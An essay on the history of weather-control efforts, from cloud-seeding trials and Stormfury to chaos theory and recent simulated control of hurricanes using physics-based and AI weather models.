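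An effect can vanish like this when someone picks control stations with half the results already in. They can, without meaning to, choose gauges that happened to catch little snow on seeded days, which makes the target look unusually snowy by comparison. Results from later days couldn't have influenced the choice, so the second half of the experiment was the fairer test.

The pilot project's overall results were inconclusive. Its staff had to pick seeding days 24 hours ahead, and forecasters of the time couldn't reliably predict suitable days that early. Supporters sorted the days by cloud-top temperature and found a pattern that agreed with Climax, but they chose that way of sorting after the experiment was over.

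### Israel: the best evidence, and a third look

For a long time the strongest case for rainmaking came from Israel. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures. Israel 1 ran from 1961 to 1967 and covered 364 days. Each day a random draw sent the aircraft to either the north or the centre of the country, and the analysts estimated that seeding added 15 percent to the rain, with a p-value of 0.009. Israel 2 ran from 1969 to 1975 and covered 388 days. The estimate for the north was 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.028. Because of these results, Israel seeded its northern clouds routinely from 1975 to 2013.

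One way to deal with natural variability is to draw lots each day to decide which of two areas to seed. For each area, analysts divide its average rain on days when aircraft seeded it by its average on days when they seeded the other. They then multiply the two ratios and take the square root. Suppose seeding does nothing, but the days drawn for the north happen to be 20 percent wetter in both areas. The northern ratio is 1.2, the other is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and the combined figure is 1, which correctly indicates no effect. Someone who looked at the areas separately would conclude that seeding had increased rain by 20 percent in the north and reduced it by 17 percent in the other area.

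Rangno and Hobbs argued that this had happened in Israel 2 in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (1995). The experiment showed no effect when both its areas were analysed together, as originally designed. The apparent gain in the north came from days that were naturally wet across a wide region, including Lebanon and Jordan. The northern control stations, which the experimenters had again selected after the experiment began, lay in a small coastal strip that happened to be unusually dry on those days. They judged that the Israel 1 result was also due to chance.

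The two sides also disagreed about the clouds. Early measurements had suggested that Israeli clouds contained little natural ice, which would leave room for silver iodide to add more. Levin and colleagues (2010) reported later flights that often found more than 100 ice crystals per litre, over ten times the earlier figure, at temperatures as high as −10 °C. On the other side, Benjamini and colleagues cite 27 research flights that often found high concentrations of supercooled water over the northern target. They also cite extra silver in the rainwater there, which shows that the seeding material got into the clouds but not that it increased rainfall.

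The Israeli water authority paid for a new trial, Israel 4, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Staff first declared a day suitable, then opened a sealed envelope to learn whether to seed. The statisticians named one main outcome, rainfall in part of the Lake Kinneret basin, and analysed it by intention to treat. For comparison, they used a computer model's weather forecast for the target area, made without any information about the seeding, instead of measurements from control stations. On unseeded days, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual rain. Rain on the coast, the old comparison, had a correlation of 0.65 over the whole experiment.

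Adjusting for the forecast removed most of the apparent effect of seeding. Average rainfall was 15.77 mm on seeded days and 13.27 mm on unseeded ones, a gain of 19 percent. But the model had forecast 11.90 mm and 10.21 mm, a difference of 17 percent even without seeding. Dividing one ratio by the other leaves an increase of about 2 percent. The published estimate is 1.8 percent, with a p-value of 0.40 and a 95 percent confidence interval from −11 to +16 percent.

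That interval includes the 13 percent from Israel 2, so the new trial did not rule out the old estimate. The trial was also smaller than planned, with 206 experimental units (periods of one or two days) instead of about 300. The organisers stopped it a year early because one more season had almost no chance of producing a clear positive result. By then the water authority could also get water from desalination plants. It weighed the cost of seeding against a small and uncertain gain, and ended the programme after 38 years.

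## Was it progress in simulation that made control look near?

Many of the boldest claims about weather control came before the first computer forecasts in 1950, which suggests that success in forecasting did not create the confidence that control was near. *Did the notion of numerical weather prediction turn out as originally expected?*, a newspaper column by the University of Wisconsin meteorologists known as The Weather Guys, attributes the first work on computer forecasting to a desire to control the weather and describes accurate prediction as a side benefit.

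### Testing the three programmes

Zworykin promised control in 1945, before anyone had a working simulation. Harper writes that control was also the expected outcome when von Neumann asked the Navy for money in the spring of 1946. The promise probably helped him get the money, though the Navy had good reasons to want better forecasts anyway. The Weather Guys go too far in calling control the primary motive, since the Navy paid for research on prediction and von Neumann also needed a hard problem for his computer.

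In April 1947, the British meteorologist Ernest Gold told the Royal Meteorological Society that a forecaster might eventually be able to "make his forecast come right" by releasing atomic energy wherever the atmosphere began to depart from the forecast. No computer had yet forecast the weather, and the new technology behind his suggestion was the atomic bomb.

Von Neumann believed that simulation would lead to control before he had a computer, so progress in simulation can't have persuaded him. If Dyson remembered the 1950 lecture correctly, von Neumann even predicted a more distant date for control as forecasting improved.

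Project Cirrus fits the simple sequence worst, because it involved no computer simulation at all. Langmuir's confidence came from a freezer, some striking flights and calculations about triggers. In December 1950 he told the press that 30 milligrams of silver iodide could, under the best conditions, liberate as much energy as an atomic bomb, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Weather Control as a Cold War Weapon*. Vonnegut's highest count, 10¹⁶ particles per gram, suggests how someone could reach such a figure:

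1. At that rate, 30 milligrams of silver iodide contains 3 × 10¹⁴ particles.
2. If each particle starts a snowflake weighing one milligram, together they freeze 300,000 tonnes of water.
3. Freezing that much water releases about 10¹⁴ joules, more than the Hiroshima bomb.

The calculation holds only if the clouds contain that much supercooled water and every particle reaches its share of it. It also leaves out where the energy goes, which is what matters for control.

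Stormfury fits the sequence best, though only in part. Simpson based his 1961 proposal on observations from aircraft. Soon afterwards, he and Joanne Malkus built a model to simulate how silver iodide would affect a single cumulus cloud. In August 1963 the project tested the model on eleven ordinary clouds, seeding six chosen at random. Harper reports that five of the six seeded clouds reacted as the model predicted, and that none of the five unseeded clouds behaved that way. If seeding did nothing and the same five clouds would have grown anyway, a random draw would put all five among the six seeded clouds only 6 times in 462, or 1.3 percent of the time.

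This advance in simulation gave the team good reason to think they could change a cloud. Encouraged by the result, they seeded Hurricane Beulah a few days later. But a model of one cloud could not show how a whole hurricane would respond. Rosenthal's hurricane model later helped the planners decide where to seed and made the Debbie result easier to believe. In both cases, simulation made people more confident in an idea they already held.

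### Orville's forty years

If success in forecasting had made weather control look near, we would expect an optimist writing a few years after 1950 to cite it as evidence. Howard Orville (1954) was well placed to do so in *Weather Made to Order?*, an article for Collier's magazine. He was a retired Navy captain with a master's degree in meteorology, and he chaired President Eisenhower's Advisory Committee on Weather Control. He also knew about the Princeton computer and described how many observation points it could handle and how many calculations it could do in 48 minutes.

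Orville predicted that within 40 years people might break up tornadoes before they formed and make weather "almost to order". He expected computers to improve forecasts, which would reduce the harm done by the weather but not give anyone control of it. Control would come later, from improvements in cloud seeding. He argued that seeding had advanced about as far in its first eight years as aviation had in its first eight, and that if it kept up that pace, people would master the weather in four decades.

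The comparison with aviation was weak. Eight years after the first powered flight, anyone could watch an aeroplane take off and know that it needed its engine to do so. The main question about seeding was whether the rain would have fallen anyway. Orville's examples came largely from people who sold seeding. One was a project for Dallas by Irving Krick, a meteorologist who ran the country's best-known rainmaking company. The water stored in the city's drainage basin rose by 363 percent in five months, while changes in four nearby basins ranged from a 22 percent fall to a 19 percent rise. The difference was large, but Dallas had not chosen its basin or its months at random, and a few local storms can fill one reservoir and miss the next.

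The article is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. Orville warned that control would require solving hundreds of unknowns, which might cost billions of dollars and take perhaps as much effort as building the atomic bomb. He wrote that seeding could not work at will, because it required a naturally occurring cold cloud with enough moisture, and that some current theories might prove unworkable. The magazine's cover, which showed a man changing the seasons with levers and push buttons, conveyed few of these reservations.

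Orville's most confident prediction was about forecasting. He thought it "entirely probable" that within ten years a daily forecast would give the start and end of freezing rain to the minute, with no errors. So he did expect far too much from computers, but in forecasting rather than control.

His committee was more restrained when it reported at the end of 1957. It found that seeding winter storms in the mountains of the western United States had increased precipitation by 10 to 15 percent, but it could not detect an increase elsewhere. Statisticians had already attacked this finding, because commercial seeders had supplied much of the data and had not chosen their storms at random. The committee mainly recommended more basic research, with the National Science Foundation in charge.

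### Reasons to believe and reasons to pay

Historians explain the optimism in different ways. Spencer Weart, who wrote the American Institute of Physics history, suggests that the bomber fleets and nuclear weapons of the Second World War may have inspired the scientists, and he gives computer models a large part in what they did next. Harper attributes the optimism mainly to officials who wanted water for their voters or a weapon for the Cold War, and who believed after the wartime successes that science could fix almost anything. She describes Fleming's book *Fixing the Sky* as placing modern weather controllers in a long line that includes mythical beings and fictional characters.

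These accounts differ partly because Weart's book is a history of climate science, where models matter a great deal, while Harper's is a history of the American state, where they matter less. The record clearly supports Fleming's point that people hoped to control the weather long before anyone could simulate it. In 1891 the federal government first paid for explosions meant to produce rain, and in the 1920s the Army backed flights that scattered electrified sand over clouds.

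Several of the causes Harper and Weart describe better explain why people paid for weather control than why they believed in it. Drought is the clearest example. In the early 1950s, water users, mostly in the West, spent $3 million to $5 million a year on commercial seeding, according to the National Science Foundation's *Weather and Climate Modification* (1965). The seeding targeted about a tenth of the country's land. By comparison, the Army's contracts with General Electric for Cirrus averaged around $140,000 a year.

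But farmers did not need much confidence to pay for seeding. Orville cited a study which found that each extra inch of rain added about $1.1 million to the value of crops in four Nebraska counties. If farmers there paid $55,000 for seeding, they would break even with a one in twenty chance of an extra inch, and a farmer facing ruin might accept even worse odds.

Fear of the Soviet Union had a similar effect. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Washington Post reported that American scientists were "seriously concerned" about losing a race to control the weather. Nate Heseltine's article, *Cold War May Spawn Weather-Control Race*, quoted Henry Houghton, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who shuddered to think what would happen if the Russians found a workable method first.

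Almost nobody knew what Soviet scientists were doing, and Harper argues that this ignorance kept the research funded. The physicist Edward Teller, who helped to create the hydrogen bomb, told senators that he would not be surprised if the Russians controlled the weather in five years or failed to do it in the next fifty. Aleksandr Obukhov, who ran the Soviet institute for atmospheric physics, was less excited and said that the best device for weather control was an umbrella. Someone as unsure as Teller about the timing may still want the government to pay for research in case control comes soon. Orville later said that Sputnik had saved research funds that officials had nearly eliminated in 1957.

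Military sponsors had reasons of both kinds. Vannevar Bush, who chaired the armed forces' Research and Development Board, took an interest within two weeks of Schaefer's first flight, because a way to bury an enemy in snow with a few pounds of dry ice was worth pursuing even if the chance of success was small. By 1949, however, the board's atmospheric panel confidently predicted that seeding would disperse 80 percent of supercooled clouds within five years and all of them within ten, though it expected much less progress with warmer clouds. The panel was extrapolating from experiments in which seeding really did clear clouds.

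The prestige of a few scientists better explains why officials believed in larger effects. When Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico proposed a federal Weather Control Commission in December 1950, he relied heavily on Langmuir's group. He modelled the bill on the atomic energy law and argued that controlling the weather was no more sacrilegious than splitting the atom. Harper thinks that senators treated prestige as expertise. They could not check Langmuir's analysis of rainfall, but they knew that he had a Nobel Prize. The Weather Bureau's staff knew far more about the atmosphere, but their evidence was largely about the limits of their knowledge.

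Von Neumann's reputation also gave weight to his predictions that people would control the weather. So the belief spread from a few eminent people, and drought and the Cold War gave others a reason to fund weather control without examining the evidence closely.

### The sceptics

The Weather Bureau complained about Langmuir but also began its own seeding trials in 1948, with the Air Force and the government's aeronautics research agency. Their Cloud Physics Project set up 55 ground stations over 160 square miles near Wilmington, Ohio, and used radar to watch for natural rain. The team found that seeding never produced rain unless natural rain or snow was already falling within 30 miles.

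Langmuir correctly objected that a circle of that radius covers more than 2,800 square miles, so rain somewhere inside it did not prove that the seeded cloud would have rained anyway. But he also claimed that seeding could set off large storms. If it could, the Ohio team should sometimes have made rain on days when none was falling nearby.

In 1950 the Research and Development Board asked four academics to examine Langmuir's claim that seeding in New Mexico had brought rain to the Mississippi Valley. They concluded that his data neither supported the claim nor ruled it out, and they asked for better-controlled experiments. The board released their report with a dissent from the Army. Almost immediately, the board's chairman had the report classified as confidential because he did not want people to connect the Defense Department with the idea that weather control was years away, if it was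 possible at all. Outsiders could easily hear Langmuir's claims, but the classification made it hard for them to read one of the best reviews of those claims.

In 1964, two years after Stormfury began, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, publicly warned that large-scale operational programmes would be "premature" because researchers had to solve many fundamental problems first. The panel expected useful weather modification eventually, but warned that the time needed "may be measured in decades", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine. This was a good judgement. The panel had no proof that control was impossible and did not claim to have any. If anything, it was too hopeful, since the evidence for useful seeding is still mixed six decades later.

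The warning had little effect on spending. Federal spending was about $7.2 million in the 1966 budget year and passed $20 million a year in the early 1970s. In December 1965 a commission appointed by the National Science Foundation wrote that weather and climate modification was "becoming a reality". This was compatible with the warning, because the commission defined modification as any artificial change in the atmosphere, including city smog, whether or not anyone intended or could predict it. Modification in that sense was certainly real, but it had little to do with control. The only thing the commission said people could deliberately and routinely do was clear supercooled fog and low cloud from an area about the size of an airport, for a short time.

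### Did forecasters believe it?

Most of the people who believed that large-scale control was only a matter of time and money, including Zworykin, Sarnoff, Langmuir and von Neumann, came from fields other than forecasting. Charney was the person best placed to be carried away by computer forecasting, but Dyson remembered him as a doubter. Many meteorologists treated forecasting and control as separate subjects. Napier Shaw, who had directed Britain's weather service, wrote in 1923 that weather control was engineering, and no more part of meteorology than digging the Channel tunnel was part of geology.

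The exceptions included Gold, Orville and Krick, who were all meteorologists. Krick also had a business to promote. Simpson was more careful, because he had a specific mechanism in mind and set out to test it.

Meteorologists were divided about smaller effects, as the drafting of the American Meteorological Society's statement on weather control shows. Houghton and two colleagues worked on it for about two years from 1951. One member of the society's council complained that a favourable view would undo 25 years of scientific progress. Others feared that Congress would ignore meteorologists if they sounded too negative. Houghton himself began to waver after the Senate hearings of March 1951, having seen that the senators had already made up their minds. He had no new evidence from the clouds. The published statement did not completely rule out such effects, but some members in the West still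 thought it too harsh on silver iodide.

Even Reichelderfer, the most stubborn of the sceptics, said he would recommend an experiment on a hurricane, in the same article in which Heseltine quoted him calling man's knowledge of the weather's basic mechanics "abysmal". Aircraft would spread fuel oil on the sea beside the storm and set it alight, in the hope that the heat would weaken the storm or change its course. He admitted that the fire might make the hurricane stronger.

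## Does chaos explain why forecasting succeeded and control did not?

Dyson said von Neumann's plan failed because von Neumann "did not know about chaos." In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they limit prediction. Dyson argued that unstable air is very often chaotic, so the small push von Neumann relied on would usually move it from one unpredictable motion to another.

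Edward Lorenz published his discovery of chaos in the equations of the weather in 1963, six years after von Neumann's death, but the phenomenon had turned up before. In 1943 Dyson heard the mathematician Mary Cartwright lecture in Cambridge on the amplifiers in early radar sets, which behaved so erratically that the Air Force blamed the manufacturers. Cartwright showed that this behaviour came from the equation describing the amplifiers. Dyson wrote that he might have saved von Neumann a lot of trouble if he had seen the connection between her work and the weather.

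His explanation is incomplete, because the atmosphere is just as chaotic for forecasters, and they succeeded. Chaos can explain the different outcomes only if it hinders control much more than it hinders prediction.

### How fast errors grow

Lorenz, who later sat on the panel that reviewed the Debbie experiment, noticed the problem when he reran part of a computer simulation of simplified weather, starting with numbers from the earlier run. He typed in only the first few digits of each, as *Topological Time Series Analysis* (2018) recounts, and this tiny difference made the two runs diverge.

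His 1963 paper produced the same behaviour with three equations, which describe a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x is how fast the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction. The variable y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. Lorenz used σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3. Plotted against one another, the three variables trace a path that looks like a butterfly. The path circles one wing a few times while the fluid turns one way, then crosses to the other wing when the fluid reverses. The number of circuits between crossings follows no regular pattern, although nothing in the equations is random.

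If two starting states differ by a small amount e₀, the difference after a time t is on average about

e(t) = e₀ × exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size its users can tolerate, E. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(E / e₀)

The error doubles every ln 2 / λ units of time. In Lorenz's equations λ is about 0.9, so errors double in roughly the time the trajectory takes to circle one wing of the attractor.

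Because of the logarithm, forecasts lengthen slowly as observations improve. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 1 degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 degrees. That takes three doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. Halving the initial error adds one more doubling, which extends the forecast to eight days. Observations a thousand times more accurate would add only about twenty days.

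In the real atmosphere, better observations probably extend forecasts by less, because small features change faster than large ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that doubling the resolution of the observations extends a forecast only by about the time in which the smallest observed features change. *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations* gives that time as less than an hour for thunderstorms. If each doubling gained 0.6 times as much as the one before, the total gain from an endless series of doublings would be only 2.5 times the gain from the first.

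This limits how far ahead people can forecast, but still allows many useful forecasts. The growth of small errors was not the main problem with Charney's 24-hour forecasts, for example, and forecasters can start again every day from new observations. A chaotic system also isn't always hard to predict in practice. Dyson pointed out that the orbits of the planets are chaotic, yet neighbouring paths never move far apart.

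### Why a small push needs a good forecast

The growth of small disturbances that makes forecasts go wrong also magnifies the effect of a deliberate intervention. Suppose that operators want to move a hurricane 320 km off its expected path, and that any displacement doubles every day. They would have to move it 160 km if they acted one day ahead, but only 2.5 km if they acted seven days ahead. Von Neumann's hope of controlling the weather rested on this kind of arithmetic, which is correct.

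The trouble is that a 2.5 km error in the observations also grows to 320 km in seven days. If a push of size p and an error of size e₀ grow at the same rate, then

(effect of the push) / (uncertainty of the forecast) = p / e₀

and this ratio stays the same however early the operators act. Acting early makes a given shift cheaper, but the operators are then less sure where the storm would have gone and where it will end up. A carefully aimed push can grow faster than a typical error, which improves the ratio, but working out where to aim it takes a good forecast. The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the same trade-off in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*. The less energy people put in, the more days ahead they have to act, and the less predictable the result.

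Dyson found a real flaw in von Neumann's reasoning. Von Neumann had treated prediction and control as suited to different regions of the atmosphere, but an operator in an unstable region needs both.

But Dyson's argument applies mainly to someone who pushes the system once and waits. An operator who keeps observing and correcting it doesn't need to predict far ahead.

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos. The motion of a chaotic system typically passes close to many repeating loops, all of them unstable, so it never stays near one for long. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to the desired loop, then slightly adjust one of the system's settings to bring it closer still. After that, a small correction on each round keeps it there.

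Small pushes can control a chaotic system, but only with frequent and accurate measurements. Suppose the system's distance from the loop doubles every round, and instruments can measure it to within 0.001. An operator who finds the system 0.01 away pushes it back, leaving an error of at most 0.001, which grows to 0.002 by the next round. After that, pushes of no more than 0.003 can hold it there. If the operator can check only every tenth round, the leftover 0.001 grows about a thousandfold between checks, to around 1, and the pushes have to be hundreds of times larger.

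Small pushes can work even against disturbances larger than the pushes themselves. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) applied a related method to Lorenz's equations, with random disturbances of up to 0.080. Pushes of no more than 0.055 could keep the system out of an unwanted state. This is a more modest goal than following one exact path, but it may be enough for people who want to avoid a disaster.

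### Hoffman's simulated hurricanes

According to Time, Ross Hoffman was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977 when he first thought of using chaos to change the weather. Forecasting centres already calculate the smallest change that will bring a simulated atmosphere into line with new observations. In 2002 Hoffman proposed using the same mathematics to find the smallest change that would bring the atmosphere into line with what people want. He expected that smaller changes would be enough as observations and forecasts improved.

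Hoffman and colleagues tried this on computer simulations of two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki in Hawaii and Andrew in Florida. Their program looked for the starting conditions that minimised

J = (size of the changes) + weight × (damage)

The damage at each point depended on the property value and wind speed there. Damage began at 25 metres per second and became total at 90. The program then adjusted the starting temperatures throughout the region over about ten rounds.

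Six hours later, Iniki's damaging winds had almost gone, but they soon came back stronger and over a larger area. The researchers had set the program to minimise damage at hour six only. For Andrew, they counted damage from hour four to hour six. Winds along the coast weakened for those two hours, but by hour eight damaging winds had spread inland. Keeping a hurricane weak would therefore take repeated interventions.

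The researchers called the energy required "enormous". They imagined supplying it from a solar power station in space, which would heat the air with microwaves. A typical design would deliver 6 gigawatts, enough to heat an area of 2 km by 2 km at the intended strength. A fully developed hurricane releases as much heat as a 10-megaton bomb exploding every 20 minutes, according to Chris Landsea of the National Hurricane Center, quoted in PBS's *If meteorologists could stop hurricanes, we would*. That is about 35,000 gigawatts, nearly 6,000 times the station's output. Bob Sheets gave a figure about eleven times as high as Landsea's.

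Hoffman and colleagues did find a reason for hope, because halving the spacing of their 20 km grid cut the energy needed by more than half. If the trend held for five halvings, to a spacing of about 600 metres, the energy would fall at least 32-fold. Nobody knew whether it would hold, but finer grids do let a program find more precisely shaped pushes.

A more basic weakness was that the researchers treated their unperturbed simulation as reality, so the program used the exact state of the storm and the exact laws it obeyed. They partly tested whether this mattered by putting the changes they had found into a simulation with better physics and a grid three times finer, where the changes still worked fairly well. But the program's data still contained no observation errors, and chaos matters for control largely because of such errors.

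### What happens when the controller has to forecast?

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, designed a fairer test. In a control simulation experiment, one run of a model stands in for nature. A separate program, the controller, receives only imperfect observations of that run and must use them to forecast and steer it. Miyoshi and Sun used Lorenz's three equations as the model, and the controller had to keep the state in one wing of the butterfly.

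The controller kept three slightly different estimates of the current state, each a plausible guess given the observations so far. Every eight time steps it went through the following cycle:

1. It received new readings of x, y and z, each with a typical error of about 1.4, and used them to correct its three estimates. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 0.32.
2. It ran a forecast from each estimate, in the most successful version for about four circuits of a wing.
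3. If all three forecasts stayed in the desired wing, it did nothing until the next readings.
4. If any forecast crossed over, it compared one that crossed with one that stayed. The difference between them gave the direction of the push.
5. It added a small push in that direction to nature at each of the next seven steps, and then the cycle began again.

Miyoshi and Sun ran each version 40 times, for 1,000 cycles a time, and counted a run as a success only if nature never left the wing. The results for four-circuit forecasts, with pushes to all three variables, were:

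| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.04 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Pushes of 0.03 were only about 2 percent of the typical error in a reading, yet they almost always worked. Randomly chosen pushes did not, which supports Dyson's view of what an undirected push would do. The table also shows that pushes below a certain size were not useful, and that above a larger size, stronger pushes did worse. The largest pushes were about as big as the distance the state moves by itself in one time step.

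A single push of 0.05 is too small to satisfy the rule that a push must be large compared with the error in the starting state. But the controller made seven in a row, which can add up to 0.35, slightly more than the error of 0.32 in its estimates. It could also push again in the next cycle. Many pushes had no immediate effect on whether nature crossed over, but Miyoshi and Sun found that they still mattered because their effects accumulated.

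Control also depended on forecast length, and mostly failed when the controller forecast less than 2.5 circuits ahead. Moving from one wing to the other takes about 2.3 circuits. By the formula for the forecast horizon, an error of 0.32 takes about five circuits to reach 10, which is large enough to put a forecast in the wrong wing. The controller therefore had time to detect a crossing and prevent it before its forecasts became useless. If the horizon had been only two circuits, the same pushes would probably have failed. In this sense prediction is part of control, as von Neumann believed, but the forecast has to stay useful for longer than the push takes to work.

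A three-variable model is far simpler than the atmosphere. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger set of Lorenz's equations, which has 40 variables in its standard version. Their controller prevented extreme events with small pushes even though it could observe only part of the system.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

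Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, then tried such a controller on a realistic simulated storm, using a detailed weather model with a grid spacing of 5 km and 50 vertical levels. They ran 101 versions of the same cyclone, each starting with slightly different humidity. One stood in for the real storm, and the other 100 formed the ensemble that the controller used to estimate what that storm was doing.

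The cyclone had three days to develop. For the next four days, the controller used hourly observations to bring its ensemble close to nature. For the three days after that, it could also intervene once an hour. The controller used a method that Yohei Sawada had tested on Lorenz's equations in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024).

The method treats the desired outcome as if it had been observed. The pressure at the storm's centre was about 955 hectopascals in the model's lowest layer, and the researchers wanted to raise it to 960, which would mean a weaker storm. Each hour the controller ran its 100 simulations one hour ahead. It then treated 960 as a measurement of the pressure at the end of that hour, and calculated which small changes at the start of the hour would best fit that measurement. If simulations with drier air in a certain place tended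 to have higher central pressure an hour later, the controller dried the air there.

The calculation produced changes to every variable at every location. The researchers kept only drying in the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre, because adding moisture or drying the air at high altitude seemed technologically unrealistic. They also used a cut-off between 0 and 1 to limit where the controller could act. At 0 it could dry every suitable point, and at 1 only the point where the effect stood out most clearly from the uncertainty.

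With cut-offs of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.925, the pressure rose and the strongest surface winds fell substantially. The higher cut-offs took longer but eventually weakened the storm by about as much. The drying was concentrated about 250 km from the centre, near strong updrafts. It reduced cloud and rain in the eyewall and therefore the heat released there, which is the opposite of what Simpson had hoped to do with silver iodide. The intervention failed at 0.95, where the pressure did not rise and cloud and rain in the eyewall did not consistently decrease.

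At the most selective settings that worked, each hour's patch could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, or 40 grid squares. An earlier study of weakening hurricanes by cooling the sea estimated that about 100,000 square kilometres would be needed. The controller found the places to dry without explicit instructions about how a cyclone works.

The drying was still large, about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over a full 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of vapour in an hour. By comparison, the crews over Debbie dropped about 125 kilograms of silver iodide in a day. Sawada and colleagues suggest reducing evaporation with a film on the sea, because the drying is equivalent to cutting evaporation by 25 to 50 percent, and such films have achieved up to 50 percent in ideal conditions. Nobody has shown that a film would survive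 hurricane winds, and crews would have to lay it in a different place every hour.

The controller's data on the storm were also unrealistically good. It received wind, humidity and temperature at every second grid point in all three dimensions, about a million points an hour, with errors of only 0.1 metres per second in the wind and 0.1 °C in temperature. Stormfury usually had one aircraft at a time measuring the wind at 12,000 feet. The controller also used the same weather model that generated the storm, so its physics was never wrong. The storm was idealised, with uniform surroundings and no land.

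Sawada and colleagues say they were not trying to show that cyclones are controllable. They did not measure how often the method succeeds, so the failure at 0.95 doesn't establish a precise minimum. But the failure does suggest that a controller with excellent information can still fail if the limits on its actions are too tight.

The experiment also relied less on chaos than its purpose suggests. The controller predicted only one hour ahead, which gave each push little time to grow, and it compensated by intervening up to 72 times. This is closer to repeated correction guided by a good model than to von Neumann's single push at the right spot.

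### Hurricane Sandy, seven days early

*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) comes closer to von Neumann's idea. It used Aurora, an AI model that learned to forecast weather from data instead of being given the equations. The paper looked for places upstream of a weather system where small differences grow fastest, and changed the simulated air once, at two or three of them, several days ahead. In a simulation of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New Jersey in 2012, changes made seven days before landfall moved the storm's track by about 322 km. In simulations of two other events, the changes made the worst of the 2021 Texas freeze about 10 °C milder and reduced the moisture carried by a 2022 storm system by about 5 percent.

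The Free Press reported that steering hurricanes might be possible "sooner than we think". This is very doubtful because of the size of the pushes that Huang and colleagues used to imitate cloud seeding. The pushes warmed the air by 6.7 to 10.4 °C. To warm it that much by freezing alone, seeding would have to freeze 20 to 31 grams of water per kilogram of air, more than all the vapour in air near a 22 °C sea. Counting the heat from vapour that settles on the new ice, seeding would still have to freeze about 8 to 12 grams, whereas Weickmann's calculation allowed for one gram.

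The paper also states that the control inputs stay below 2 percent of the system's energy, but that figure comes from two of Lorenz's simple models, not from the Sandy experiment. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), says that real interventions involve physics its simple model leaves out, and that searching for the best push in a full model of the atmosphere is computationally impractical.

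The simulation moved Sandy's track but did not show that anyone could choose it, so by this report's definitions it showed influence without control. Emanuel pointed out that the new track still passed dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket. Huang told Gizmodo that the aim was only to show that a small push could produce a measurable shift, and that a working system would have to keep correcting the storm's course.

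AI models add another problem, because a program that searches one for effective pushes may find pushes that work only because of errors in the model. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) tested this on 219 episodes of extreme rain with GenCast, another AI weather model. An existing method that directly optimised the push removed almost all the rain in the target area from the forecast, in some cases without adding any nearby, which is physically unrealistic. The paper's own method kept the forecast closer to the kinds of weather the model had learned and moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas.

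They could not check either result against reality, because nobody had carried out the interventions. Aurora's shift of Sandy needs a similar check. Running the same pushes in several physics-based models would show whether the shift depends on the peculiarities of one AI model, though it would not prove that the pushes would work.

### How much of the failure was due to chaos?

Chaos was rarely the first obstacle in the real programmes. Even if storms had not been chaotic, Stormfury would have had too little supercooled water, and freezing it would have added only as much heat as the clouds themselves released in 31 seconds. Seeding would, if anything, have been less likely to work, because the project relied on the storm to amplify a weak push.

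Wrong physics is therefore the best explanation for Stormfury's failure, followed closely by weak control authority. The two are hard to separate because the researchers overestimated their authority as a result of misunderstanding the clouds. Poor observation ranks third because it did not cause the seeding to fail, though measurements of water and ice inside the clouds could have revealed the mistake years earlier.

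Langmuir's claims about steering hurricanes failed mainly because he had no working theory of how seeding could turn a storm. Chaos would have made a storm's path hard to forecast more than a few days ahead, but Hurricane King came ashore two days after the seeding.

Dyson's diagnosis fits von Neumann's plan better, because the plan depended on small pushes made early. But the plan never got far enough to fail because of chaos. Von Neumann had neither the aircraft nor a model that could calculate where to send them. If someone had built both, the growth of errors would have become a serious obstacle. Operators could have partly overcome it with repeated corrections, as Miyoshi and Sun's controller did, but they would have needed far better observations and many more flights than von Neumann had in mind.

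The simulations support this ranking, though they can't prove it. In simulations, a controller with plentiful observations, correct physics and a strong enough means of acting can often steer a chaotic system, but it fails when its pushes are too weak. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues, 2024) reports no known study that had controlled severe weather in the real world. It names two main challenges: finding a practical way to push the atmosphere and calculating the best push. Chaos is part of the second challenge. The paper's method for calculating pushes cut the rain from a simulated cloud by about 10 percent, but it is valid only over short periods in which chaos has little effect.

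Forecasters needed good physics and observations too, but they did not need a way to change the weather. They could also compare every forecast with what happened the next day, so they found their mistakes quickly. Chaos limited how far ahead they could predict, but a three-day forecast was still useful. A hurricane programme with no effective way to change storms had nothing comparable to offer.

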